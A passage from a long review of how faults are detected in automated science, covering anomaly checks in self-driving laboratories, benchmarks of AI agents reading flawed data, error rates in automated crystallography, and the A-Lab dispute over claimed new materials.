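Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₊ + σ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each kind of control. Suppose the positive controls average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the negative ones 10 with a standard deviation of 4. Z′ is then 0.70. If a worn dispenser raises both standard deviations to 12, Z′ falls to 0.20, well below the 0.5 that laboratories commonly require. The number reveals that something is wrong with the plate without anyone having to guess the cause beforehand.

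In a self-driving laboratory, the statistical model that chooses the experiments can also be used to question their results. For a setting x, it predicts a value μ(x) with an uncertainty s(x). If the measurement itself has noise σ, the software can calculate how surprising a result y is:

z = [y − μ(x)] / √[s(x)² + σ²]

In the RAISE campaign, the control program recorded failed droplet measurements as contact angles of 180°. If the model had predicted 67° with an uncertainty of 4°, and the measurement noise was 3°, a value of 180° would have been more than 22 standard deviations from the prediction. Software that held such results for inspection might have kept them out of the model. This check is weaker in unexplored regions, where the model's uncertainty, s(x), is large and few results count as surprising. A real discovery would also trigger it, so the laboratory still needs someone or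 something to find the cause of each flagged result.

Some systems also have rules for when to involve a person. The software that Möller and colleagues describe restarts a campaign after an unexpected fault, unless the fault is bound to happen again, as with an impossible recipe. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, the software stops and waits for a person. It treats two faults as the same if the error type and device match, ignoring details such as volumes and times, which change with every run.

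Few of these systems have a measured detection rate for real faults. The camera that Setty and colleagues tested missed every partial dispense of water, so automatic inspection can run all night and still fail to detect a common fault.

### Faults that automatic checks miss

A detector works best on faults its designers anticipated. *A VLM-based Method for Visual Anomaly Detection in Robotic Scientific Laboratories* (2025) gave a vision-language model up to four levels of guidance on what to look for in pictures of a chemistry robot at work. In one example, the model identified the anomaly only with all four levels. In another, it succeeded at the third level but failed at the fourth because it misinterpreted the added description of the anomaly. Someone who knows the experiment must therefore write the guidance, and that person may have learned what to include by seeing things go wrong at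 the bench.

Other faults escape because the detector and the optimizer rely on the same sensor. Suppose a camera reads every contact angle 5° too high. If f(x) is the true angle for mixture x, the recorded value is

y = f(x) + 5°

A camera that reads every angle 5° too high records the same values a perfect camera would if every true angle were 5° larger. The optimizer cannot distinguish the two cases, whichever mixtures it tries. The check for surprising results cannot detect the error either, because the model was trained on the same shifted values. An optimizer with a target of 65° would settle on a mixture whose true angle is 60°, and every check would pass.

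Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a general condition for this problem in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*. If two explanations predict the same records for every experiment the laboratory can run, no adaptive choice of experiments can separate them. The laboratory then needs outside information, such as a sample with a known contact angle or a second instrument that works differently. Slow drift creates a similar difficulty if a program keeps updating its definition of a normal run, because the drift gradually becomes part of that definition.

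People at the bench can make this mistake too, as the Glasgow physicists did when several runs gave the same low Q for sapphire. But a person's eyes and nose are extra sensors that do not share the main instrument's faults. A chemist who glances at a droplet will not see an error of 5°, but will see that the droplet is neither a flat film nor a perfect bead. A laboratory that removes the chemist loses this crude second measurement unless it installs another.

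### Whether AI agents notice anomalous data

AI agents based on language models might fill part of this gap, because they can read logs, draw plots and flag possible problems that nobody programmed them to check for. Early results were poor. When chi-raag gave the gorilla data to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025, both concentrated on summary statistics such as averages and missed the picture. Given the plot as an image, both noted that the pattern looked artificial, but neither recognised a gorilla.

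*When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) introduced a test called bluffbench, which uses data that contradict common expectations. In one dataset, larger diamonds cost less than smaller ones. Posit, which develops the test, says on its page *AI and machine learning* that none of the models tested correctly reported this trend. They instead described the usual rise in price with size.

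Newer models have largely overcome that weakness, so Posit (2026) made a harder test. In bluffbench2, an agent works through an ordinary analysis and draws a plot with a subtle flaw, such as readings from a stuck sensor or measurements in different units. The agent scores a full point for mentioning the flaw unprompted and half a point for mentioning it when the user asks what the plot shows. In July 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. Models usually caught more obvious versions of the same flaws, so Posit attributes the misses to their vision rather than reluctance to speak up. They also did worse when they added a fitted line to the plot before looking at the data. Posit believes that human data scientists are better at this, but gives no human scores.

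*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested whether agents question a false result during a longer investigation. The agents, which used models from 2025, explored research questions from 30 neuroscience papers, and the test sometimes gave them a plausible result that contradicted the paper. An agent counted as catching the false result if it immediately asked to repeat the study. When Cui showed models the false results on their own and asked whether the results were valid, many models were right only about half the time, roughly as often as if they had guessed. During the investigation, the share of false results that agents caught could fall below half. Cui concludes that long tasks erode the agents' judgement.

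That conclusion does not follow from the hit rate alone, because the agents almost never asked to repeat a study with a true result. Suppose an agent questions 30% of false results and 1% of true ones. Its sensitivity is then

d′ = z(30%) − z(1%) = −0.52 + 2.33 = 1.81

which is far better than guessing. Its criterion is 1.43, so it needs strong evidence before it objects. The agents in Cui's test may have been too trusting rather than unable to tell false results from true ones.

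A test from September 2026 found nearly the opposite problem, that models often raise false alarms about sound data. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 203 tasks based on real life-sciences data. They planted defects in some datasets and left others sound, with the same instructions for both. The models accepted the sound data in only 19 of 64 evaluations (30%). Claude Opus 5 accepted five of its eight sound datasets, and GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, accepted one. If 20 of 1,000 results were faulty, agents that behaved this way would raise about 690 false alarms, which is more experiments than most laboratories could repeat. The rate is uncertain because each model saw only eight sound datasets.

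The models were better at finding defects than these false alarms suggest. They earned perfect scores in 61% of the evaluations that tested whether data were fit to use, and in 34% of those that tested an analysis. One analysis task involved a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA. The mark covers broad regions, but the software's default setting is meant for narrow peaks. With that setting, the software runs without an error and produces a result that looks complete, but it breaks the regions into fragments and underestimates their total size. A self-driving laboratory could pass on a plausible wrong answer like this.

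Recognising a problem did not always change what an agent concluded. In 126 (30%) of the 425 evaluations where an agent fully identified the problem in an analysis, its conclusions received only half credit because they did not properly reflect the problem. The models also differed in how they handled evidence that conflicted with their expectations, as a discovery would. Kimi K3 proposed a hypothesis in 92% of such cases, while GPT-6 Astra declined to do so every time.

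Test questions can themselves be faulty. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) examined a benchmark of 193 questions about biological data and found 22 that could be settled by a set statistical calculation on the supplied data. For four of the 22, the data did not support the official answer, so an agent that correctly reported what the data showed would have lost marks.

Current agents are useful as additional readers of data but not as the only ones. They catch many planted defects, and on RAISE an agent identified the mistaken 180° convention. They can also overlook a stuck sensor or reject good data. Their rapid progress on the first bluffbench suggests that some of these weaknesses may not last, though even a better agent cannot recover information that the sensors never recorded.

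### Whether scientists learn to read the records

If software handles the routine work, scientists could use the time saved to learn to interpret its data. Maqsood, Chen and Jacobsson (2024) argue in *The Future of Material Scientists in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* that every science and engineering degree should teach machine learning, and that researchers should value data from failures as well as successes. Working with that data could give scientists a different kind of experience. Someone who has studied thousands of pressure traces would know what an ordinary one looks like, just as a bench scientist knows the ordinary sound of a pump.

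But scientists may not use the time this way, and the head of the commercial biofoundry said that his customers mostly leave their data unread. Some designers even want to make reading it unnecessary. In *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation*, Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues (2025) observe that people still check quality in automated laboratories and deal with problems such as bubbles and pipetting errors. They propose laboratories that monitor and maintain themselves, so that users can order an experiment without knowing anything about conditions inside. Such a laboratory might catch more faults than today's, but its users would have little reason to learn what a fault looks like in the records.

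The best evidence that records and software can help people find errors is the experiment with *DiscoveryAgent*, in which reviewers with audit access found fourteen times as many errors as reviewers without it. The reviewers were machine-learning researchers, and the paper they examined contained 36 planted errors. Those with audit access found only about a tenth of these. They received saved states of the system that had written the paper, along with AI agents that could answer questions about its work. The other reviewers had no AI tools, so the AI assistance may account for as much of the difference as the additional records.

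It is also unclear whether reading records can replace experience at the bench. If Felin and colleagues are right that data look odd only against an expectation, scientists need some way to form expectations. Reading thousands of traces might be enough for them to recognize a failing pump, but it might not lead them to ask whether a plate sits flush on its heating block when no sensor measures the temperature inside the plate.

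*Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a registered plan for a randomised trial that bears on part of this question. The researchers intend to recruit 50 students, from senior undergraduates to doctoral candidates, and test whether AI feedback that indicates its own reliability helps them detect major problems in research. They will also check whether the feedback makes students raise more false concerns or stick with the AI's mistakes, which could show whether students are judging better or just objecting more.

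## Automated crystallography: do more wrong structures get through?

Crystallographers began handing work to software decades before anyone built a self-driving laboratory. They also deposit their results in public databases, often with the measurements, so others can recheck them years later. If automation makes scientists worse at catching faults, more faulty structures should now be entering those databases.

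In *Some reflections on symmetry* (2019), Clegg, of Newcastle University, argues that crystallographers are losing expertise and that automation is partly to blame. He writes that fewer scientists now learn the principles of the field, and that some who haven't learned them determine structures for other people as their job. In 2016 an American conference held a session on the problem, titled "Things we no longer need to know".

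### From a crystal to a list of atoms

An analyst mounts a crystal, often less than a millimetre across, in an X-ray beam. An instrument called a diffractometer turns the crystal and records thousands of spots, or reflections. The rest of the work has six steps:

1. Find the unit cell, the box that builds the whole crystal when repeated in every direction. Three edge lengths and three angles describe it.
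2. Measure how strong each reflection is and work out the crystal's symmetry.
3. Recover the phases. The detector records the strength of each scattered wave but not how its crests line up with those of the others, and a map of the crystal's electrons requires both.
4. Decide which element each peak in the map represents, and add the hydrogen atoms.
5. Refine the model by adjusting it until the reflections it predicts match the measured ones.
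6. Check the result.

Software can now carry out all six. Lehmann (2024) writes in *Can you still get “Marshed”?* that some systems deliver a finished structure within minutes of someone mounting the crystal.

Many of the errors come from assigning the wrong symmetry. A crystal's space group is the full set of operations, such as rotations, reflections and inversions through a point, that leave its repeating pattern looking the same. An analyst who picks one of the 230 space groups with too much symmetry forces different atoms to be identical, and one who picks too little treats identical atoms as different. Canossa (2025), in *Useful practices in single crystal diffraction analysis of reticular structures*, warns that automatic procedures assign the highest symmetry that the unit cell's dimensions allow, even though the atoms inside may be arranged less symmetrically.

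SHELXT, the program most analysts now use for the third step, also helps to choose the space group. It first solves the structure without assuming any symmetry, then tests possible space groups (Sheldrick 2015, *SHELXT*). But it tests only those that fit the symmetry class already specified for the diffraction pattern, so it can't correct that class if it is wrong.

Twinning makes a crystal's symmetry harder to judge. A twinned crystal consists of pieces that grew together in different orientations. When the reflections from two pieces fall on the same spots, the pattern can look like that of a single, more symmetrical crystal.

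Crystallographers measure how well a model fits the data with the R factor:

R = Σ | |F_obs| − |F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|

F_obs and F_calc are the measured and predicted amplitudes of a reflection (the square roots of its intensity), and the sums run over all reflections. A perfect fit gives an R of zero, and good structures of small molecules usually have an R of a few percent. A related number, R_int, measures how much reflections differ when the proposed symmetry requires them to be equal. A low R does not show that a structure is right, since incorrect structures often have good R values, as Raymond and Girolami (2023) note in *Pathological crystal structures*.

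Many journals require authors to run their results through a validation program called checkCIF before publication. It checks the Crystallographic Information File (CIF), in which crystallographers store a structure, for problems such as atoms that are too close together, odd bond lengths, unexplained electron density and missed symmetry. The most serious alerts are levels A and B.

Raymond and Girolami stress that many errors escape such programs because finding them requires thinking like a chemist. In 2007, for example, a crystallography journal published the structure of a "novel heterocyclic compound" of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen that was actually borax, a common mineral. The authors had confused neighbouring elements, mistaking boron for carbon and some of the oxygen for nitrogen. One clue was that the supposed nitrogen atoms seemed to vibrate unusually little. None of the ingredients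 contained boron, but Raymond and Girolami suggest that it may have leached out of a glass vessel at 140 °C. Someone used to working with hot solutions in glass might have considered that possibility.

### A twin that looked like extra symmetry

Clegg's first example of a pitfall is an organic compound from commercial research. Two angles of its unit cell measured 90.08° and 90.16°, and the third was 116.35°. The symmetry of a monoclinic crystal forces two of the angles to be exactly 90°, while a triclinic crystal lacks this symmetry and would have angles so close to 90° only by coincidence. The stated uncertainty was only 0.002°, so the two angles differed from 90° by about 40 and 80 times that amount. But diffractometer software has a reputation for understating uncertainties, so Clegg looked for other evidence.

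That evidence conflicted. Reflections that should be equal under monoclinic symmetry differed a good deal, giving an R_int of 13.2%, which is poor but not unknown for samples of this kind. Yet the diffraction pattern looked convincingly symmetrical by eye. Some reflections that should be absent in the most likely monoclinic space group were present, but with only about a tenth of the average intensity. SHELXT readily solved the structure as either triclinic, with two symmetry-independent molecules, or monoclinic, with one.

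| | Triclinic | Monoclinic | Triclinic, with twinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_int | 5.3% | 13.2% | 5.3% |
| R | 5.8% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Largest ratio of observed to calculated intensity (K) | 4.01 | 7.47 | 1.09 |
| Highest unexplained peak (electrons per cubic ångström) | 1.32 | 0.83 | 1.13 |

The lower R of the first triclinic model is weak evidence for it, because a model with more adjustable parameters is expected to fit better. The monoclinic model also left a smaller unexplained peak. The telling clue was K, the ratio of the average observed intensity to the average calculated intensity in a group of reflections. K should be close to 1, but in at least one group it reached 4 in the triclinic model and more than 7 in the monoclinic one.

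Large K values together with two angles near 90° suggested a twin to Clegg. In this kind of twin, one piece is rotated by half a turn relative to the other, and each measured intensity is a mixture:

I_obs(h, k, l) = (1 − α) I(h, k, l) + α I(h, −k, −l)

Here h, k and l are the three whole numbers that label a reflection, and α is the smaller piece's share of the crystal. Refinement gave an α of 0.168. Suppose a reflection has a true intensity of 2 and its partner has one of 100. The detector will record 0.832 × 2 + 0.168 × 100 = 18.5 for the weak reflection, about nine times its true value. It will record 83.5 for the strong one, which is only 16% too low. A twin therefore shows up most clearly among the weak reflections. The mixing also multiplies the difference between the two partners by 1 − 2α. Here that reduces the difference by about a third, which helped to make the pattern look monoclinic.

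Once Clegg included the twin, the triclinic model was clearly better, with an R of 4.3% and a largest K of 1.09. But PLATON, the program behind checkCIF's symmetry test, still found that every non-hydrogen atom fitted the monoclinic space group, and suggested changing to it.

An untrained user would probably have begun with the right symmetry, because both the diffractometer software and a second data-processing program indicated triclinic. With an R of 5.8%, that user would have had little reason to suspect a twin. A conscientious user might then have followed PLATON's suggestion and ended up with the wrong space group, an R of 6.5% and a smaller unexplained peak. Either structure would have looked publishable. The refinement program's output included the K values, but an untrained user would not have known how to interpret them. A confidentiality agreement prevented Clegg from publishing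 the compound, so nobody else can recheck the case.

### How often routine work needs an expert

Twinned crystals like Clegg's are fairly common. Virovets (2024), in *Single-crystal XRD*, counted the difficult cases among 270 structures of boron- and silicon-containing compounds that a university service had solved for one research group in two years. The work was meant to be routine, but 28 of the crystals had the kind of twinning that Clegg describes, and eight other cases involved different complications, such as a change of structure on cooling or a pattern that never exactly repeats. These 36 cases make up 13% of the total. The figure may differ for other compounds, and Virovets did not report how many of the 36 an automatic program would have got wrong.

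Lehmann, who works at a Max Planck institute for coal research, writes that chemistry degrees teach only the most basic crystallography. More and more users of these programs see no need for further training, on the grounds that people can drive a car without understanding its engine. Lehmann says this leads to errors. For instance, the software overlooks weak reflections and produces a unit cell that is too small or too symmetrical. The user then chooses the wrong space group and mistakes the consequences for disorder, in which atoms seem to occupy two or more alternative positions. Lehmann's remedies include basic training and taking the alerts seriously. The abstract draws on cases from Lehmann's laboratory and refereeing but gives no figures.

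Such a mistake can last, as it did with iodine azide, an explosive compound. Müller, Ivlev and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Crystal Structure Determination Has its Pitfalls*, found that every earlier analysis had missed half of the reflections because those were so weak. As a result, the unit cell came out at half its true size, and the nitrogen atoms seemed to occupy overlapping positions, each filled half the time, with some of them colliding. They warn that a model built on a wrong cell can still agree excellently with the reflections that the software kept.

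They recovered the correct cell from the original images by lowering the threshold at which the software counted a spot as a reflection. When they lowered it too far, stray spots from attached crystal fragments again led to a wrong cell, so someone had to judge the setting. The first faulty structure dates from 1993, before today's push-button packages. Experienced scientists can evidently miss this kind of fault too, since two of the people who corrected the error had themselves worked on a later faulty analysis.

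In Clegg's other two examples, the decisive clue came from the people who had made the compound. Molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and a crystal with an inversion centre must contain both in equal numbers. For a compound measured in 1997, the software favoured a space group with an inversion centre, which gave a disordered ring and an R of about 7%. But the sample was thought to contain only one form. In a space group without an inversion centre, the disorder disappeared and R fell to 4.6%. The structure of the second compound, which contained cobalt, needed two corrections. The chemists first pointed out that a ring that looked flat should be puckered, and then said that they had started from an ingredient with only one handedness.

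Clegg reran both data sets in a newer program, SHELXT, which ranked the right space group first each time. In these cases, better software had replaced some of the expertise that the original analyses required. PLATON, however, still suggested the wrong space group for both compounds.

Someone who knows the rule about handedness can also catch an error when the software has worked properly. Raymond and Girolami describe a paper on a potential drug ingredient whose authors said that X-ray analysis had "unequivocally" established which mirror-image form they had made. The space group they reported has an inversion centre, so the crystal must have contained both forms. An information analyst at Chemical Abstracts Service, which indexes the chemical literature, noticed the contradiction, and the authors published a correction.

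Puschmann, who spoke at the same conference session as Lehmann, is more optimistic in *Automation in small-molecule crystallography* (2024). Puschmann works for OlexSys, the company behind the popular crystallography program Olex2, and writes that interested chemists, rather than professional crystallographers, now determine many and perhaps most structures. Puschmann also uses the comparison with cars, but concludes from it that courses should teach people to drive safely rather than to understand the engine. According to Puschmann, users can see almost all real problems by examining maps of unexplained electron density together with the right statistical graphs, even if the cause is harder to find.

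Clegg's twin partly supports this claim, because the K values did show that something was wrong. The map alone would have misled a user, since the highest unexplained peak was smallest in the wrong model. Someone who had learned only to respond to alerts would have followed PLATON to the wrong answer, so avoiding the error required some knowledge of how the underlying methods work.

### Whether wrong structures have become more common

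Richard Marsh spent decades correcting the space groups that other people had assigned to crystal structures, so often that crystallographers spoke of getting "Marshed". In *Space groups P1 and Cc*, Marsh (2009) surveyed recent structures in two space groups with little symmetry, where analysts are especially likely to have missed some. The share of structures assigned too little symmetry fell in Cc from about 10% in the early 2000s to less than 5% by 2009, but stayed close to 8% in P1.

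CCDC's *CSD Space Group Statistics* (2026), which covers about 1.4 million structures in the Cambridge Structural Database, puts each of the two groups at about 1% of the total. An 8% error rate in P1 would therefore affect fewer than one structure in 1,000 overall. Henling and Marsh's *Some more space-group corrections* (2014) found a similarly low rate across all space groups. It surveyed about 100,000 recent entries and identified 156 (0.16%) with apparently inappropriate space groups.

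The longest record comes from inorganic compounds. Avdeev (2024), in *Search for missing symmetry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD)*, used three programs to check 223,076 entries and found 1,458 (0.65%) that fitted a higher symmetry than reported. The yearly share settled at about 0.5% around the 1980s, when crystallographers developed programs to search for missed symmetry, and has stayed there. If growing reliance on automation were producing more of these errors, the share should have risen. Avdeev may still be right to suggest that the errors persist because people rely too much on automatic routines with default settings.

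The known rates of missed symmetry have therefore stayed level or fallen as automation spread. Schwalbe, an honorary research fellow at the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, also writes in a review that these errors are "now waning", but he finds other errors in atomic coordinates surprisingly common, even in recent files.

These figures are only weakly reassuring, for three reasons. First, the surveys that measured change over time covered only structures assigned too little symmetry, an error that software can detect from the published coordinates. The monoclinic version of Clegg's twin would have had too much symmetry, which someone could discover only by going back to the measurements. Second, Avdeev counted only atoms that matched the higher symmetry to within a millionth of an ångström, and notes that a looser limit would have caught many more structures. Third, checking programs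 improved over the same period, so they may have been removing errors that people had become more likely to make.

Even a clear trend would not show whether anyone had lost a skill. Suppose trained analysts get 1% of structures wrong and untrained users 3%. If p is the share of structures that untrained users solve, the overall error rate is

e = 3% × p + 1% × (1 − p)

When p, the share of structures solved by untrained users, grows from 20% to 60%, the error rate rises from 1.4% to 2.2%, even though nobody has become less skilled. If better software then halves both groups' error rates, the overall rate drops to 1.1%, which is lower than at the start. Untrained users still make errors three times as often as trained ones. To separate these effects, researchers would need to know who solved each structure and how that person had trained, which the space-group surveys did not report.

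During the COVID-19 pandemic, protein crystallographers and other structural biologists worked unusually fast, releasing more than 2,000 structures of the virus's proteins within months. Gao, Thorn and Thorn (2023), in *Errors in structural biology are not the exception*, report that a group of specialists reviewed the structures and at first blamed the many errors on haste. But the R values of the X-ray structures were about as good as those of other protein structures, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that modern methods are robust. They also point out that errors are common in protein structures generally, and R is a poor guide to these errors.

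One of the errors, a misplaced stretch of nine amino acids, began in a structure of the machinery that copies the genetic material of the earlier SARS virus. At least 12 later structures of the COVID-19 virus were based directly or indirectly on this one. The error survived even when the new data were good enough to show the correct positions, because researchers trusted the model they had started from.

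### Errors that CrystalX finds, and those it can't test

Some of the best evidence for automation comes from *CrystalX* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024). This deep-learning program takes over at the fourth step, when an analyst would decide which element each peak represents and where the hydrogens belong. It identifies a peak partly by the distances and angles to its neighbours, as a chemist would. Zheng and colleagues trained it on structures published before 2018 and tested it on 8,834 from 2018 to 2024.

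CrystalX identified every non-hydrogen atom correctly in 94% of the test structures. SHELXT, which makes a first guess at the elements while recovering the phases, did so in 46%. Analysts normally correct that first guess, so the lower figure does not mean that more than half of the structures people solve with SHELXT are wrong. The comparison shows how much of that correction a program can now do.

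CrystalX still failed fairly often on harder structures. It got every atom right, including the hydrogens, in 24 of 37 structures with weak data, compared with two for a standard automatic procedure using Olex2. It solved 22 of 43 large structures, while the standard procedure solved none.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for mistakes in the published structures. An automatic filter picked out 10 of 1,559 structures from leading journals for which CrystalX's version might be better, and manual inspection confirmed that the published version was wrong in nine. The errors included confusing elements that scatter similarly and misplacing or omitting hydrogens. Zheng and colleagues cite five papers whose faulty structures had raised no level A or B alert in checkCIF. The 1,559 structures may contain more errors, because the filter would not have caught a mistake that CrystalX repeated.

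This is direct evidence that software can detect faults that authors, referees and an older program missed. It is weaker evidence about skilled people. Zheng and colleagues call the nine mistakes expert errors, but if Puschmann is right about who solves crystal structures, some of the authors may have had little training. One of the nine matches what Olex2's automatic hydrogen command produces, so the analyst may simply have accepted the program's output.

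CrystalX does not check for the kind of error that concerns Clegg. It starts from SHELXT's electron density map, after SHELXT has chosen a space group. If that choice is wrong, CrystalX will label the atoms of a wrong arrangement. The test also treated the published structures as correct, so a program could not score higher by correcting their symmetry. Zheng and colleagues left out disordered structures, although false disorder was the main warning sign in iodine azide and in both of Clegg's single-handed compounds. They explain that programs would have to learn to handle disorder from analysts' intermediate decisions, which authors rarely publish. *Generative Refinement* (2025) describes another AI system, which works directly from the reflections and resolved some disorder in porous materials called metal-organic frameworks.

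Automatic systems increasingly use checkCIF to decide when they have finished. *NeuDiff Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that analyses neutron diffraction data, which are similar to X-ray data. On one reference crystal, it cut the time from raw data to a publishable file from 435 minutes to about 90, and the file had no level A or B alerts. The absence of these alerts is a reasonable minimum standard, but several of the wrong structures that CrystalX found had also met it. Slides from an International Union of Crystallography workshop (IUCr, 2023) note that current validation largely reflects the crystallography of the 1990s and examines only the final submitted file. A person who solves a structure by hand also sees the images and the rejected reflections, which contained the answer in the case of iodine azide.

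### What referees missed

In 2010 the editors of *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, a journal that published several thousand crystal structures a year, announced that authors had fabricated at least 70 of them. According to the editorial (Harrison, Simpson and Weil, 2010), the fabricators took genuine measurements of a known compound and changed one or more atoms in the model, for example from copper to zinc or nickel. Swapping such similar elements made the R factor worse, but not by enough to cause alarm. In the worst case, they reported 18 supposedly new compounds from a single set of data.

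Some of the resulting structures were chemically impossible, yet they had passed the referees. Ton Spek, who wrote PLATON, came across the fraud while testing the journal's checking programs on back issues. The programs raised alerts about how some bonded atoms vibrated and about odd distances between metals and their neighbours. When Spek investigated these alerts, he found that authors had swapped metals and reused data. A second program compared the deposited measurements and confirmed that supposedly different compounds had identical data, apart from small changes to the unit cell. The journal retracted 39 more papers that April because of problems with the data or wrongly assigned atoms, according to the notice *Retraction of articles* (2010).

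Software found what referees had missed, but only because someone asked why the alerts had appeared and the journal had kept the measurements. The fraud also went unrecognized partly because editors thought it almost inconceivable that anyone would fake a crystal structure. They had noticed problems in other submissions and rejected them, but blamed incompetence or honest mistakes.

Newer programs check whether a structure is physically plausible. Šlepavičius, Vaitkus and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Foundational Machine Learning Potentials*, used machine-learning models of the forces between atoms to move the atoms of published structures until the forces balanced. A large movement suggests an error. The researchers ran one model on 317,457 structures from the Crystallography Open Database and compared four on a selected set of 524. All four detected missing hydrogens,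 and at least some detected wrongly assigned elements and two previously unreported coordinate errors. But no model found every type of error, and one distorted correct structures in which a metal atom sits between two carbon rings. When the researchers inspected 327 structures by hand, they found no single cut-off that separated valid structures from invalid ones, so someone with chemical knowledge still has to decide which flagged structures are wrong.

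The best-known case of a program misleading experts concerns MsbA, a bacterial protein that moves molecules across the cell membrane. Over several years, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published structures of MsbA and a related protein based on data processed with a homemade program that contained an error. *A Scientist's Nightmare* (Science, 2006) reports that the group retracted three papers in Science and acknowledged wrong structures in two others. All five were eventually retracted, and according to The Scientist, other papers had cited them 729 times.

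The blog post *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007) attributes the problem to a wrong sign in the program. The error was discovered after Kasper Locher, who had once worked in the same laboratory as Chang, published the structure of a similar protein in 2006. According to *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions*, one helix in Locher's structure pointed the opposite way from its counterpart in Chang's. Finding the error required an independent structure for comparison, much as finding a constant error in one instrument requires a second instrument.

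Other scientists already had evidence against the structures. The 2007 post quotes the biochemist Gregory Petsko, who wrote that several researchers could not publish results that seemed to contradict the structures. Petsko knew of at least one who had been refused a grant for the same reason. These researchers had found the anomaly, but reviewers treated their data as wrong for about five years.

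## The A-Lab dispute: what was missed, who noticed and why

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. By January 2024, a group of outside chemists had concluded that none of the 41 was new. The A-Lab group corrected the paper in 2026 but stood by most of the identifications. The paper included the diffraction patterns, so the critics examined much the same data as the software and the A-Lab group had.

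### How the A-Lab made and identified its compounds

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures and their calculated energies. The database labels a structure "theoretical" if it is not in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of known structures. The group selected theoretical compounds that should be stable or nearly stable, then removed those that appeared in two collections of published data or would react with air. Of the 146 that remained, they chose 58 whose ingredients were easy to get. They believed 52 of these had never been reported.

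For each target, software trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five recipes. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program suggested new ingredients or temperatures. The A-Lab tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and 130 of them (37%) appeared to produce their target.

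Software analysed the powder patterns in two stages. First, a neural network predicted which compounds were present. The group trained a separate network for each target, using 200 simulated patterns for every compound that might turn up. Nobody had measured the targets, so the group simulated their patterns from calculated structures. The program ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of its connections switched off, and used the share that gave the same answer as its measure of confidence. Versions of one network can all give the same wrong answer, particularly if the right compound was not among those used in training.

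The second stage was Rietveld refinement, the standard way to test an identification against a whole powder pattern. The analyst supplies a structure for each compound thought to be present. A program then calculates the pattern that the mixture should give:

y_calc = background + Σ (amount of each compound × its calculated peaks)

It adjusts the amounts, the sizes of the unit cells, the widths of the peaks and so on, to make the following number, a relative of the R factor, as small as possible:

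R_wp = √[ Σ w (y_obs − y_calc)² / Σ w y_obs² ]

Here y_obs is the measured count at each angle, the sums run over all angles, and the weight w is usually about 1/y_obs, because larger counts have more random noise. Refinement improves the structures someone has supplied but does not generate others.

At the A-Lab, a trained program made the adjustments. According to the supplement to the corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues rewarded the program for lowering R_wp and penalised it for crashing the refinement software or wasting steps. They trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, for which it recovered roughly the right proportions. This training taught the program to fit a given structure, but not to check whether a different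 one would explain the pattern better. When the automatic fit was poor, a person analysed the pattern by hand.

### What the critics saw in the patterns

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on social media soon after the paper came out. Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton, then proposed that they examine it together, according to Chemistry World (2024). The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reviewed 43 compounds: the original 41 and two that the A-Lab group later obtained with manual help. The team traced the patterns from the published figures, which loses some quality, and did not claim that its own fits were definitive.

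The A-Lab group had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes, and Leeman and colleagues found at least one fault in 35 of them:

| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 | How a specialist can spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit | 18 | The calculated pattern lacks strong peaks that the instrument measured |
| Analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | The two structure files disagree |
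| No evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 | Peaks that the ordering should cause are missing, or too weak to judge |
| Compound already known | 3 | It appears in the literature |

A poor fit is the easiest error to see, because analysts plot the calculated pattern over the measured one. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the published fit left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues explained all the obvious peaks with four known substances, two of which were leftover starting materials. In another sample, the unexplained peaks belonged to chromium oxide. Chemists who heat chromium compounds often find it as an impurity, so they would know to look for it.

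R_wp is a poor substitute for looking at the plot. Suppose the model misses a small peak that rises 100 counts above a background of 100 over ten points of the scan. This adds 10 × 100²/200 = 500 to the sum in the numerator of R_wp. If the model instead gives 9,300 counts rather than 10,000 over ten points of a strong peak, it adds 10 × 700²/10,000 = 490. The first error could mean that the sample contains something else entirely, while the second may only mean that the peak shape is slightly wrong. A program that only minimizes R_wp would give the two errors about equal weight.

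The most common fault concerned compositional disorder. In real compounds, similar elements often share positions in the crystal at random, and the X-ray pattern then looks as if an average atom sat at each shared position. The calculations behind the Materials Project instead assign every element its own positions. An ordered crystal like this usually has a larger repeating unit or less symmetry than its disordered counterpart, which can produce extra peaks in the X-ray pattern.

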